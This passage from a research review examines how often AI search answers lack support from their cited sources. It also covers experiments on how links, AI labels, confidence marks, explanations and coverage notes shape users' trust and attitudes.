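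| Audit | Systems | What could provide support | Unit counted | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | Four search products, 2023 | The statement's own citations | Statement | About 50% |
| Venkit and colleagues (DeepTRACE) | Three search products, 2025 | Any listed source | Relevant statement | 23–47% |
| EBU | Four assistants, 2025 | Cited sources, as judged by journalists | Whole answer | 31% |
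| Webb | AI Overviews, early 2026 | Highlighted passages | Claim | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, spring 2026 | Full text of any cited page | Claim | 11% |

The lower rates in 2026 may reflect real progress, but we can't tell from the table because the systems, the questions and the definition of failure all change from row to row. The rates in the two rows for AI Overviews differ by a factor of three, even though little time separates them.

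### Unsupported claims and false claims

A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, so these rates don't measure how many claims are false. One expert who tried the answer engines called a sentence true and valid but said the cited source didn't seem to contain it. A correct temperature counts as unsupported if the weather page has since changed.

A cited page can also fully support a false claim, like the one about Jake Paul's win. Thomas Germain, a podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first in an invented hot dog eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, according to the Miami Herald, Google was listing him as the top hot-dog-eating tech journalist and citing his win. Cited pages may also be AI-generated. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get into generated answers, cites an analysis in which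 a detector classed about 16 percent of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. That number is approximate because detectors make mistakes.

When a cited page contradicts the answer, the answer is more likely to be wrong. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organization's website, which lists him. The page can also be wrong, and sometimes the sources disagree. Google said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, citing a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. A newspaper report from the time shows that the museum opened in May 1986.

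Oumi's test allows a rough comparison because it scored both whether each overview was correct and whether the cited pages supported its claims. About a third of the claims were unsupported in overviews that answered the question correctly, compared with about half in overviews that got it wrong. An unsupported claim is therefore a weak sign that the answer is wrong. A user who rejected every overview containing one would have rejected 842 correct answers to avoid at most 137 wrong ones.

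## How citations and AI labels affect trust

People can see at a glance that an answer has a link or an "AI Overview" label, but they have to open the linked page and read some of it to find out whether it supports a claim. The link or the label could change how much they believe the answer before they check it.

### One text, six presentations

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested such cues in spring 2024 on 4,927 people who roughly matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read the same nine answers from the Google feature later renamed AI Overviews. Five addressed policy debates, such as whether more gun control would raise or lower crime. The other four covered inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change.

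All six groups saw the same text, presented in different ways. One group saw it as plain text and was told that AI had written it. A second group saw it laid out as a featured snippet and was falsely told that AI had not written it. The other four groups each saw it as an AI answer with one addition: links, colored highlighting, ratings from other users or Google's own description of the feature.

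After each answer, participants used a 7-point scale to rate how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. The trust score is the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| What changed | Trust | Willingness to share | Probability of so large a trust gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
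| Ordinary-search presentation instead of AI | +0.043 | +0.141 | 27% |
| Links added to the AI answer | +0.091 | +0.121 | 3% |
| One invalid link instead of all valid links | −0.021 | −0.008 | 41% |
| Highlighting added | −0.157 | −0.179 | Under 1% |
| Only doubtful passages highlighted, instead of doubtful and well-supported ones | −0.338 | −0.490 | Under 1% |
| User ratings added | +0.018 | +0.022 | 64% |
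| Low user ratings instead of high ones | −0.213 | −0.286 | Under 1% |
| Google's description added | −0.011 | +0.011 | 77% |

These gaps are small. A gap of 0.043 would arise if one participant in 23 scored the ordinary-search version one point higher and everyone else scored both versions the same. The gap for links would arise if one participant in 11 did so.

The last column comes from a robustness test. Li and Aral shuffled the group labels at random 500 times and counted how often chance produced a gap as large as the real one. For the AI presentation, this happened in 27 percent of the shuffles, so the headline finding that people trust AI search less than traditional search failed the test. The main analysis had found this difference significant, probably because it treated each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people. The finding that people are less willing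 to share AI answers passed the test.

The experiment compared two labels and layouts for the same text. The "traditional search" group saw a single answer in a box, with no list of links to choose from, so even a solid result would not have shown that people trust generated answers less than a ranked list.

### Why bad links worked as well as good ones

Links raised trust by about the same amount whether or not one of them was bad. Li and Aral tested this by replacing one link in some answers with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. The bad link lowered measured trust by 0.021 points, which is close to zero. Given the margin of error, the true loss could be around 0.05, or roughly half of what links added.

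Participants may not have opened the bad link. Adding links led to about 0.33 extra clicks per page. If all of these went to links, participants opened about one link for every three answers, and it was often a valid one. The experiment therefore shows that people overlook a single bad link, but not that they would trust an answer whose links were all bad.

Google's answer on how governments fight inflation happened to be wrong. It recommended more government spending and lower tax rates, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral therefore left it out of their comparison of valid and invalid links. Yet this was one of only three topics on which links significantly raised average trust, even though the title of the cited article could have alerted readers to the mistake.

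### Highlighting, ratings and Google's description

The highlighting marked claims in orange if the researchers had found conflicting evidence online and in green if a valid reference backed them. Li and Aral report that the highlighting lowered trust even when an answer had both colors. However, the averages suggest that trust hardly changed for answers with both colors and fell by about 0.33 points for those with only orange marks, assuming participants saw the two versions equally often.

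Lower trust may have been the right reaction to the orange marks, since the evidence on those claims conflicted. But participants rated whole answers, so the experiment can't show whether they doubted the marked claims in particular or just took the color as a bad sign.

The user ratings were random numbers. Some participants were told that a certain percentage of users, between 65 and 95, had found such information helpful, and others were given a figure between 5 and 35 percent. Showing high instead of low ratings changed trust more than twice as much as adding links did.

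Google's description gave the feature's purpose and limitations and stated that high-quality web results reduce errors. On average, it had no effect on trust. It raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, but only about 125 of those who read it were in this group. The same description accompanied all nine answers, including the faulty one on inflation, so it gave newcomers a reason to trust the feature without helping them tell good answers from bad ones.

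People with a college degree trusted the AI presentation more than people without one, while links raised trust more among those without a degree. Aral and colleagues later took this as a sign that less educated people are more vulnerable to errors in AI search. That is plausible, but neither group noticeably benefited from the links as evidence, and the experiment did not test which group was better at spotting wrong answers.

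### Citations on people's own questions

People may judge an answer differently when they want to know it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. The answers had zero, one or five citations, which the researchers' system found by searching Google for pages that matched the finished text. For some participants, the system replaced these with random pages from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over one showed the page's address.

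Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the detailed results are less clear. In the statistical model, a citation added 0.394 points and randomness subtracted 0.268, leaving about a third of the gain (0.126). Ding and colleagues report only one direct comparison between random citations and none, and it covers only answers whose citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly below the 7.73 for answers without citations. Like Li and Aral's main analysis, this one appears to treat each person's ratings as independent, which makes small effects look more certain than they are.

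Few participants checked the citations. They hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8 percent), and 58 percent of those who saw citations never hovered over one across ten questions. Hovering shows only a web address, so the share who compared an answer with its source must have been even smaller.

Participants trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, people check because they already have doubts. But some may have lost trust after checking because the citation's address looked wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants chose when to check. Those who had hovered over a random citation did not trust the next few answers any less, which suggests that seeing it had little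 lasting effect.

### A larger and newer test

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) did not clearly reproduce the effect of citations. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half of the screenshots showed a right answer and half a wrong one. Some displayed source icons, some indicated the chatbot's confidence, and others did neither.

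Answers with source icons alone received the second-highest trust ratings of the six designs, but they did not score significantly higher than answers with no indicator. Icons in a screenshot are a weaker cue than links because participants can't open them. Each participant also rated only one answer, which made small differences harder to detect. The result suggests that a search engine can't rely on source icons to increase trust much, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect from links.

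Participants trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Average trust differed by only 0.084 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person who saw a right answer would report more trust than one who saw a wrong answer about 52 percent of the time. After the researchers revealed which answers were right, that figure would be about 91 percent, and the indicators no longer made any difference.

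People cared a great deal about correctness but could hardly tell whether an answer was correct. One wrong answer gave labetalol doses of up to 7,400 milligrams a day, about three times the maximum in the right answer. A reader without medical training has no reason to find one number stranger than the other. The source icons were presumably meant to help with this, but they were static and contained no information about the dose.

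Interviews help explain why citations can persuade people who don't open them. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said that with a link, "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Seymour and colleagues found that citations made Copilot's answers more trustworthy to their 20 participants, who didn't feel a need to check them. These users took a link as evidence of effort.

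### What an AI label does

Outside search, researchers have found clearer penalties for AI labels. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in the people and organizations that used it. In another study it describes, people preferred AI-written answers when the source was hidden, but the preference weakened once they learned AI had written them.

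A label can lower trust without changing what people think of the content. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that readers found news articles with an AI label less trustworthy even though they rated the articles accurate and fair. Someone might accept every fact in an article and still object to how the newspaper produced it. Li and Aral's score combines accuracy, bias and trustworthiness into one number, so it could hide a difference between how people rate the content and how much they trust it.

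The setting may also matter. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes evidence that the penalty arises where readers expect a mixture of human and AI writing. A Google results page is such a mixture, because generated text sits above links to pages that people may have written. But each participant in Li and Aral's experiment saw nine answers of the same kind. With no other kind to compare them to, participants may have had little reason to rate the AI answers lower.

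In an experiment with 99 people, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024, *Why Would You Suggest That?*) had participants play reporters choosing a headline with help from a language model. Some of the model's suggestions came with a deliberately false justification. Participants trusted all the suggestions about equally when they rated them one at a time, but ranked those with false justifications lower when they compared them side by side. Someone who reads a single overview is in much the same position as a participant rating one suggestion, unless they also read the links.

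### Summaries that change people's minds

A generated answer can change what people think of its subject, which trust ratings don't measure. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 2,004 American adults. Each saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page had twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of only the benefits or only the harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page. The control group saw no summary but could read the same information, because every claim in the summaries came from the results on the page.

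Participants then rated their attitude to the product or practice, their intention to use it and their support for a related policy, each from 1 to 6.

| What participants saw | Attitude | Intention | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of benefits | 3.81 | 3.59 | 2.25 |
| No summary | 3.43 | 3.45 | 2.18 |
| Summary of harms | 3.05 | 3.10 | 1.84 |

Attitudes moved about 0.38 points in whichever direction the summary leaned. Xu, Dash and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.052 for attitudes, 0.018 for intentions and 0.017 for policy. This statistic is the share of the differences between people that goes with the summary they saw, after allowing for the topic, their familiarity with it and their trust in AI:

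partial eta squared = variation due to the summary / (variation due to the summary + unexplained variation)

The summary accounts for about 5 percent of the remaining variation in attitudes and under 2 percent in the other two measures. By a common rule of thumb, 1 percent is a small effect and 6 percent is a medium one.

Five percent is not negligible for a 100-word text, given how much people's views on raw milk already differ. If we chose at random one person who read about benefits and one who read about harms, the first would have the more favorable attitude about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the summaries had no effect. Across the millions of people who might see the same overview, this would be a considerable shift.

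The evidence for effects on intentions and policy support is weaker, because only the summaries of harms differed significantly from the control group on these two measures. The policy scores are also hard to interpret. Participants rated their support for restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk, yet the score was lowest after a summary of harms. This fits the researchers' conclusion only if they reversed the scale, which their description of the measure doesn't mention.

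A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes slightly more than one in the middle (partial eta squared of 0.004), and placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy. Moving overviews down the page would therefore probably not remove their influence on people who still read them.

The result may have had little to do with AI. The summary repeated one side's claims, so participants read those arguments twice and the opposing ones once. A one-sided paragraph by a human editor might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not include one for comparison. Real overviews are not always so one-sided. Participants gave their ratings minutes after reading, so the experiment could not show how long the change lasted.

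### How people can distrust AI and still follow it

In these findings, people are wary of AI text yet adopt its point of view. This may be because the arguments persuade them even when they are wary of the source. For example, someone who reads in an AI summary that raw milk can contain *E. coli* may rate the summary low on trustworthiness and still hesitate to drink raw milk.

An experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) supports this explanation. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one. The researchers could rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, even though 97.8 percent of participants remembered the label afterward. The label accurately identified who was talking but gave people no reason to reject the arguments. *AI labeling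 reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) similarly found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects.

On a results page, people may also miss the label. About 20 percent of participants in the summary experiment were wrong about whether their page had contained an AI summary. Xu, Dash and colleagues suggest the label's small type may have been one reason. When they left these participants out, the results were much the same.

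Summaries of benefits significantly changed attitudes only among participants whose general trust in AI was above about 3.4 on a 6-point scale, while summaries of harms changed attitudes regardless of trust. Perhaps people heed warnings even from sources they doubt because ignoring a true warning is worse than avoiding a harmless food. If so, overviews that exaggerate a danger would be the most likely to mislead skeptical users.

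### Whether stated trust predicts behavior

Most of this evidence consists of ratings by paid participants who had nothing to lose if an answer was wrong. In Li and Aral's experiment, the participants also had not chosen the questions. These ratings may not match what people do when an answer matters to them.

Li and Aral found that for each additional point of trust, participants spent 1.1 seconds less on the page and clicked 0.11 times more. They infer that people who trust AI may evaluate its answers less critically. But participants spent roughly 50 seconds on each page, and trust explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in time, so it was almost useless for predicting how long someone looked at an answer.

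Adding links to the answers raised trust, but participants with links spent 5.9 seconds longer per page than those who saw only the AI text. Highlighting lowered trust, but participants spent 5.1 seconds less. These results also fit poorly with the idea that trust makes people careless. People may have used the links to explore, or they may have taken the orange highlights as permission to move on.

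People's own reports of their checking are no better a guide. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers. Yet mouse movements in Ding and colleagues' study show that participants left nine out of ten cited answers unchecked. Both findings can be true, since people may check the few answers that matter to them or verify them in some other way. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites Pew data showing that, in everyday searching, users click the sources in Google's AI summaries in only 1 percent of visits.

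A better test would record what people do with an answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) measures trust with a questionnaire and reliance by how often participants accept an answer as correct. When the answers include both right and wrong ones, this method can also show whether people accept the right ones. The trust experiments by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues were not designed to measure this. Both date from March and early April 2024, when far fewer people had seen generated answers in search, so the effects they found may be larger or smaller now.

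### What an unopened link can tell a reader

A cue helps someone judge an answer only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. In terms of odds:

odds that the answer is right, after seeing the cue = odds before × (how often right answers have the cue / how often wrong answers have it)

Every overview in the spring 2026 crawl had at least one source, so the mere presence of a link gives readers no reason to be more confident in an answer. If 90 percent of those overviews are right, then an overview with a link has the same 90 percent chance of being right.

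Opening the link only slightly changes the odds that an overview is correct. In Oumi's test, the cited passages supported about two-thirds of the claims in correct overviews and half of those in wrong ones. If the reader checks one claim and finds support, the odds rise to about 12 to 1, or 92 percent. If the reader finds no support, the odds fall to about 6 to 1, or 86 percent. Checking several claims, or the one that contains the answer, should reveal more.

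An unopened link can still help users by naming a source they may recognize and letting them check the answer. But as an explanation of whether to believe the answer, it works like the random user ratings in Li and Aral's experiment, which also affected trust without containing any information about the text. A search company that measured success by trust alone would have reason to add more links but little reason to make sure they support the answer.

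Citations are more useful when readers can see the evidence without leaving the answer. In the experiments by Law and colleagues, readers could hover over a number to see the steps behind it, and these citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate.

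## Explaining confidence, limits and missing viewpoints

Citations give readers somewhere to check an answer. Search systems can also attach explanations meant to help people judge it on the spot. Researchers have tested confidence marks, notes on an answer's limitations, reasons written by the model, and notes on what the answer leaves out. For the claim that corn gluten meal stops crabgrass seeds from sprouting, these might read (in invented wording):

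- **Confidence mark:** "60% confident"
- **Limitation note:** "Most of the pages found belong to shops that sell corn gluten meal."
- **Reason:** "Corn gluten meal contains compounds that keep seedlings from growing roots."
- **Coverage note:** "The pages found also recommend hand weeding and herbicides, which this answer leaves out."

All of these are further output from a system that may already have made a mistake, so they can be wrong too.

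### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a search system can turn the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into a confidence score. The system can also prompt the model to rate its confidence, or have it answer the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the share of answers that are correct, so that 80 of every 100 answers marked "80% confident" are right.

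Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write a word, not how likely the statement is to be true. A false number that many web pages repeat may get a high probability, and a correct statement may get a low one because the model could have worded it in several ways.

Confidence in a search system's answer can also mean several things. *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (Łajewska, Spina and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes confidence that the retrieved passages contain a complete answer, that a short response covers those passages well enough, and that the model's text is accurate. For the crabgrass claim, a system could have very high confidence that it copied a shop's page correctly but little evidence that the product works, and a single percentage can't express both.

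### Highlighting doubtful numbers

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) studied people choosing between two SUVs. Participants had to find the one with more cargo space relative to its length. This question has a right answer, and finding it takes four measurements and some division.

The first experiment had 90 participants and did not use confidence marks. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in text without links. The tool cut the average time per decision from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On easy comparisons, both groups chose correctly more than nine times out of ten. On a comparison involving the Toyota 4Runner, 93 percent of the search engine users chose correctly, compared with only 47 percent of those using the tool. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based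 Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the study, explains that the model tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, while the task called for seats down. Nobody who received a wrong answer searched again, and the two groups rated their results about equally reliable.

In the second experiment, 120 people used one of three versions of a similar tool. One showed measurements in green if the model had given them a probability above 50 percent and in red otherwise, another showed only the red marks, and the third showed plain text. For 47.2, the color depended only on the probability of "47". On the hard comparison, 58 percent of those who saw both colors chose correctly, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only red and 26 percent of those who saw plain text.

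The marks helped because they prompted people to search again. Some participants began by asking the tool to compare the two vehicles directly. Those who saw marks made 5 follow-up searches after 24 such questions on an easy comparison, which the tool answered correctly, and 15 after 31 on the hard one. Participants without marks hardly ever followed up. Li and Aral could not tell whether the orange highlights in their experiment made readers doubt the claims that deserved doubt, but in this study people checked more when there was an error to find.

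The researchers made sure the confidence marks were informative, however, by giving the model the true measurements for everything except the first query of the last comparison. Low confidence therefore mostly coincided with likely mistakes. Real token probabilities may be less helpful, and Spatharioti and colleagues note that training on human preferences can worsen their calibration. In an ordinary search, the 4Runner's seats-up figure might well have been marked green, because it is a real measurement of the right car. Even with these unusually good marks, more than four in ten participants chose the wrong vehicle.

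### What "85% confident" means to people

A calibrated score would still help only people who understood it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about mock-ups of confidence scores. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Some thought "85%" was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

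In the experiment with screenshots, four of the six designs included a high or low confidence mark, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On a 5-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with a high mark and 3.62 with a low one. Ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by about 0.15 points, so an arbitrary mark affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

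Most of the people interviewed had preferred percentages to words such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, percentages earned the least trust of the six designs, though the differences were small. In the researchers' survey of AI users, 79 percent thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, and 59 percent said the same about everyday questions. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among their least common ways of checking an answer.

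After participants learned the correct answer, their trust fell most when the chatbot had been confident and wrong. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious confidence marks may be preferable. Such marks might protect a chatbot's reputation, but if nearly every answer had a low mark, the marks would not help readers decide which answers to check.

### Warnings that don't fit the answer

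A limitation note describes a weakness in an answer or its sources. To write one, a system has to detect the weakness, for example by checking how old the pages are, whether their owners sell what they recommend, or whether the query has several meanings or the passages contradict each other. Łajewska and colleagues assumed that such detectors exist and wrote the notes by hand, which let them study how people react to them.

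They recruited 160 crowd workers in the United States. Each rated three-sentence answers to ten questions, such as how the country had reacted to the Black Lives Matter movement. Some workers got good answers, and others got answers with factual errors, gaps or a one-sided view. Most versions came with a source and a confidence score, plus a limitation note where one applied. For some groups, the researchers made these explanations misleading:

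- The source was the opening of a Wikipedia page on the general topic, which did not support the answer.
- The confidence score was low for good answers and high for flawed ones.
- The limitation note described a problem that the answer did not have.

Workers gave the confidence information lower ratings when the scores were reversed, which Łajewska and colleagues interpret as a sign that the workers noticed the mismatch. False limitation notes did not significantly change the ratings, although the researchers had meant them to be easy to spot. One kind warned that the question was ambiguous when the real problem was a controversial topic. No workers mentioned the mismatched sources in their comments.

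This makes sense if people use what they already know. Someone who has followed the news can compare a score with their own impression of whether an answer about Black Lives Matter is right. But they would have to look at the sources to judge a warning that the sources are out of date.

The evidence about limitation notes is weaker than it sounds. Good answers with truthful explanations had no limitation note, so part of the comparison was between a false note and no note. Workers also rated each type of explanation only once, after reading all ten answers, and only 16 people saw each version.

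The format of the explanations made no clear difference to how useful people found the answers. Confidence appeared as a percentage in the text or as bars like a phone's signal bars, and limitations appeared as a sentence or a warning box. Workers slightly preferred the sentence for limitations and the bars for confidence, though one complained about the "wifi connection symbol" and wanted a percentage.

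Users rated both good and flawed answers most useful when the answers had no explanations. Explanations take time to read and may also make people more critical. If they do, a lower rating for a flawed answer is a sign that the explanation helped, and a company that chose explanations by user satisfaction might remove the ones that work.

General warnings that a system makes mistakes are easier to produce because they don't require detecting any particular mistake. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research and finds weak and mixed evidence that such warnings work. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, and in another study they improved error checking in three kinds of task.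 For a weather overview, a note that the forecast may have changed might therefore help users more than Google's usual reminder about mistakes.

### Reasons that fit any answer

A model gives reasons for an answer by writing more text. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that this text is an argument for the answer and need not describe how the model reached it. But nine of the 16 people they watched use ChatGPT took its responses as at least partly explaining how it had reached its answers.

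For their main experiment, they chose 12 two-choice questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, in a separate prompt, why the wrong answer was correct. It gave a paragraph of reasons both times. Each of the 308 participants saw eight responses, half of them wrong. Responses included the reasons, three links to real and relevant pages, both, or neither.

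The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Good decisions if 50% of answers are right | Good decisions if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
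| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Reasons and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Giving reasons with an answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, while giving sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. People often accepted wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions on which intuition misleads. Reasons also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. After a wrong answer on its own, 65 percent said they would be likely to ask one, compared with 28 percent when the answer came with reasons.

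The design that leads to the most good decisions depends on how often the system is right. Showing sources alone works best when half the answers are wrong, as in the experiment. Above about 57 percent accuracy, showing both reasons and sources works better. This calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate system the same way, which the experiment didn't test. It also counts every mistake equally, and people shown both reasons and sources still accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers. The experiment used good sources, so the result may not hold for links that don't support the answer.

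Reasons can help users notice a wrong answer when they visibly contradict it. The response claiming that Brazil has more than two-thirds of the continent's people gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. Three of the 12 wrong responses with reasons contradicted themselves in this way. Participants accepted these three 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for wrong responses whose reasons were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, so those questions may also have been easier. Because participants still usually accepted the contradictory answers, Kim and colleagues propose detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them.

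### When another model explains the evidence

A system can also help people check an answer against its source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to do this. Their 162 participants judged AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals, covering details such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

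| What participants could consult | Time per judgment | Correct judgments | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 60% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it if exactly 30 percent of the answers in each group were wrong. The groups did not differ significantly in the overall share of answers they judged correctly, which hides how many errors the third group missed. If half the answers had been wrong, then at the same acceptance rates the explanation group would have judged about 69 percent of them correctly and the full-article group about 82 percent.

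The explanation also raised trust in the AI that wrote the answers, to 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the full article. Participants who saw the explanation trusted it no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

Part of this effect may come from the model's instructions. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had told the model to justify the answer. For some wrong answers, the model explained the mistake anyway. A model with neutral instructions might mislead people less. The researchers suggest testing explanations that argue both for and against an answer.

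When the answer was a location or the name of a technology, the form of help made little difference. For lists and summaries, the full article led to significantly more correct judgments than the model's explanation. AI Overviews are usually closer to these summaries.

### Telling people what the answer leaves out

A coverage note lists topics or viewpoints missing from an answer. Łajewska and Balog compared such notes with two explanations about sources. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same question and rated which they trusted more. The researchers had built the better answer from relevant passages with broad coverage, and the weaker one from narrow passages or from the model's memory alone. Workers then rated the same pair again with truthful explanations added.

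The workers favored the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the weaker answer to the better one. There were 100 comparisons for each type of explanation.

| Explanation | What it told workers about the weaker answer | Switches to the better answer (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding (passages linked to individual statements) | Nobody can reliably check its claims against sources | 27 |
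| Attribution (a list of supporting passages) | It has no traceable origin | 23 |
| Coverage (a note on how broad the answer is) | It covers one aspect and may miss certain others | 19 |

The study had only 21 workers, and the six who completed every task supplied 180 of the 300 judgments. The differences between the three types could easily be due to chance. They could also come from the questions, which were mostly factual for grounding and attribution but often controversial or a matter of opinion for coverage.

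The overall improvement is large enough to take seriously, but the explanations came close to telling workers which answer was better. Even so, workers did not favor the better answer in 135 of the 300 comparisons. Some preferred the weaker one because it was clearer or gave practical advice. One worker saw no benefit in a broader view for a question specifically about meat dishes, so a note that the answer omitted vegetarian dishes would not have helped.

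### When the question already leans one way

Coverage notes have to address the user's choices as well as the model's. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether conversational search increases selective exposure, people's tendency to seek information that agrees with them. They asked 115 people to research universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt relief and then write a short essay. Participants used an ordinary search engine, a chat system with references, or a chat system without them.

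For each topic, all the systems searched the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. Participants who used conversational search still asked more biased questions than those who used web search. A second experiment, with 213 people, used a chat system that favored one side, and the bias got worse when that side matched the user's view.

Balanced source documents can still lead to a one-sided answer, because people choose what to ask about. Suppose someone asks only how much universal health care would cost. An answer could cover every cost and still leave the person with half the debate. Comparing the answer with the question would not reveal the gap, but a coverage note based on comparing the question with the wider topic could mention the arguments about access to care.

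The wording of a question also affects Google's overviews. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) describes a week of searches in January 2026 on two topics. One was "chemtrails", the belief that the trails behind aircraft are part of a program to modify the weather or climate. The other was the 15-minute city, an urban planning idea that conspiracy theorists regard as a plot to monitor and control residents. For each, the researchers compared ordinary queries with ones that reflected belief in the conspiracy, such as "15 minute city segregation".

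The conspiratorial queries produced notably different overviews. Most rejected the theory, but often with little more than a statement that it was misinformation. For 15-minute cities, 12.5 percent of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The overview for a query comparing 15-minute cities with "smart cities control" described control as the point "where critics focus their backlash". The ranked lists also had problems, including YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. Google replied that overviews match web content to the words in a query, as traditional search does, and that the vast majority are accurate.

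Such cases may become more common as people type longer questions. According to conference notes on snurb.info about related research, conversational queries are more likely to reveal what the searcher believes, while earlier audits of search engines used very short queries.

The study also shows how a coverage note could do harm. If an overview of 15-minute cities omitted the claim that they are a surveillance plot, a system that counted viewpoints might list that claim as a missing perspective, which would create the false balance the researchers criticize. On universal health care, by contrast, leaving out one side would deprive readers of serious arguments.

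### What an honest coverage note would need to know

To report what an answer leaves out, a system needs a list of what a good answer could include. It can make one from the pages it retrieved, but those pages may have the same gaps as the answer. Suppose the pages discuss five aspects of 15-minute cities and the answer covers four. The system can calculate that the answer covers 4/5, or 80 percent, of what the pages discuss. If another five important aspects appear only on pages it never fetched, the answer covers just 4/10, or 40 percent, of the whole topic, and the system has no way to calculate that figure.

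Variety scores like the one Aral and colleagues used don't solve this problem, because they can show that an answer is narrower than the ranked extracts but not what it leaves out. A system could widen its list by running extra searches with neutral or opposing wording. For "15 minute city segregation", it might also search for "15-minute city" and "evidence on 15-minute cities and segregation". The note would then have to make clear that the user's wording had narrowed the results.

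The system also has to determine which omissions matter. It needs to account for how strong the evidence for a missing view is, so that it doesn't present a conspiracy theory as a neglected opinion. It also needs to account for what the user wants, so that someone looking for meat dishes isn't told about vegetarian cooking. Finally, it should record which sources it could not use, such as publishers that keep their pages out of generated answers.

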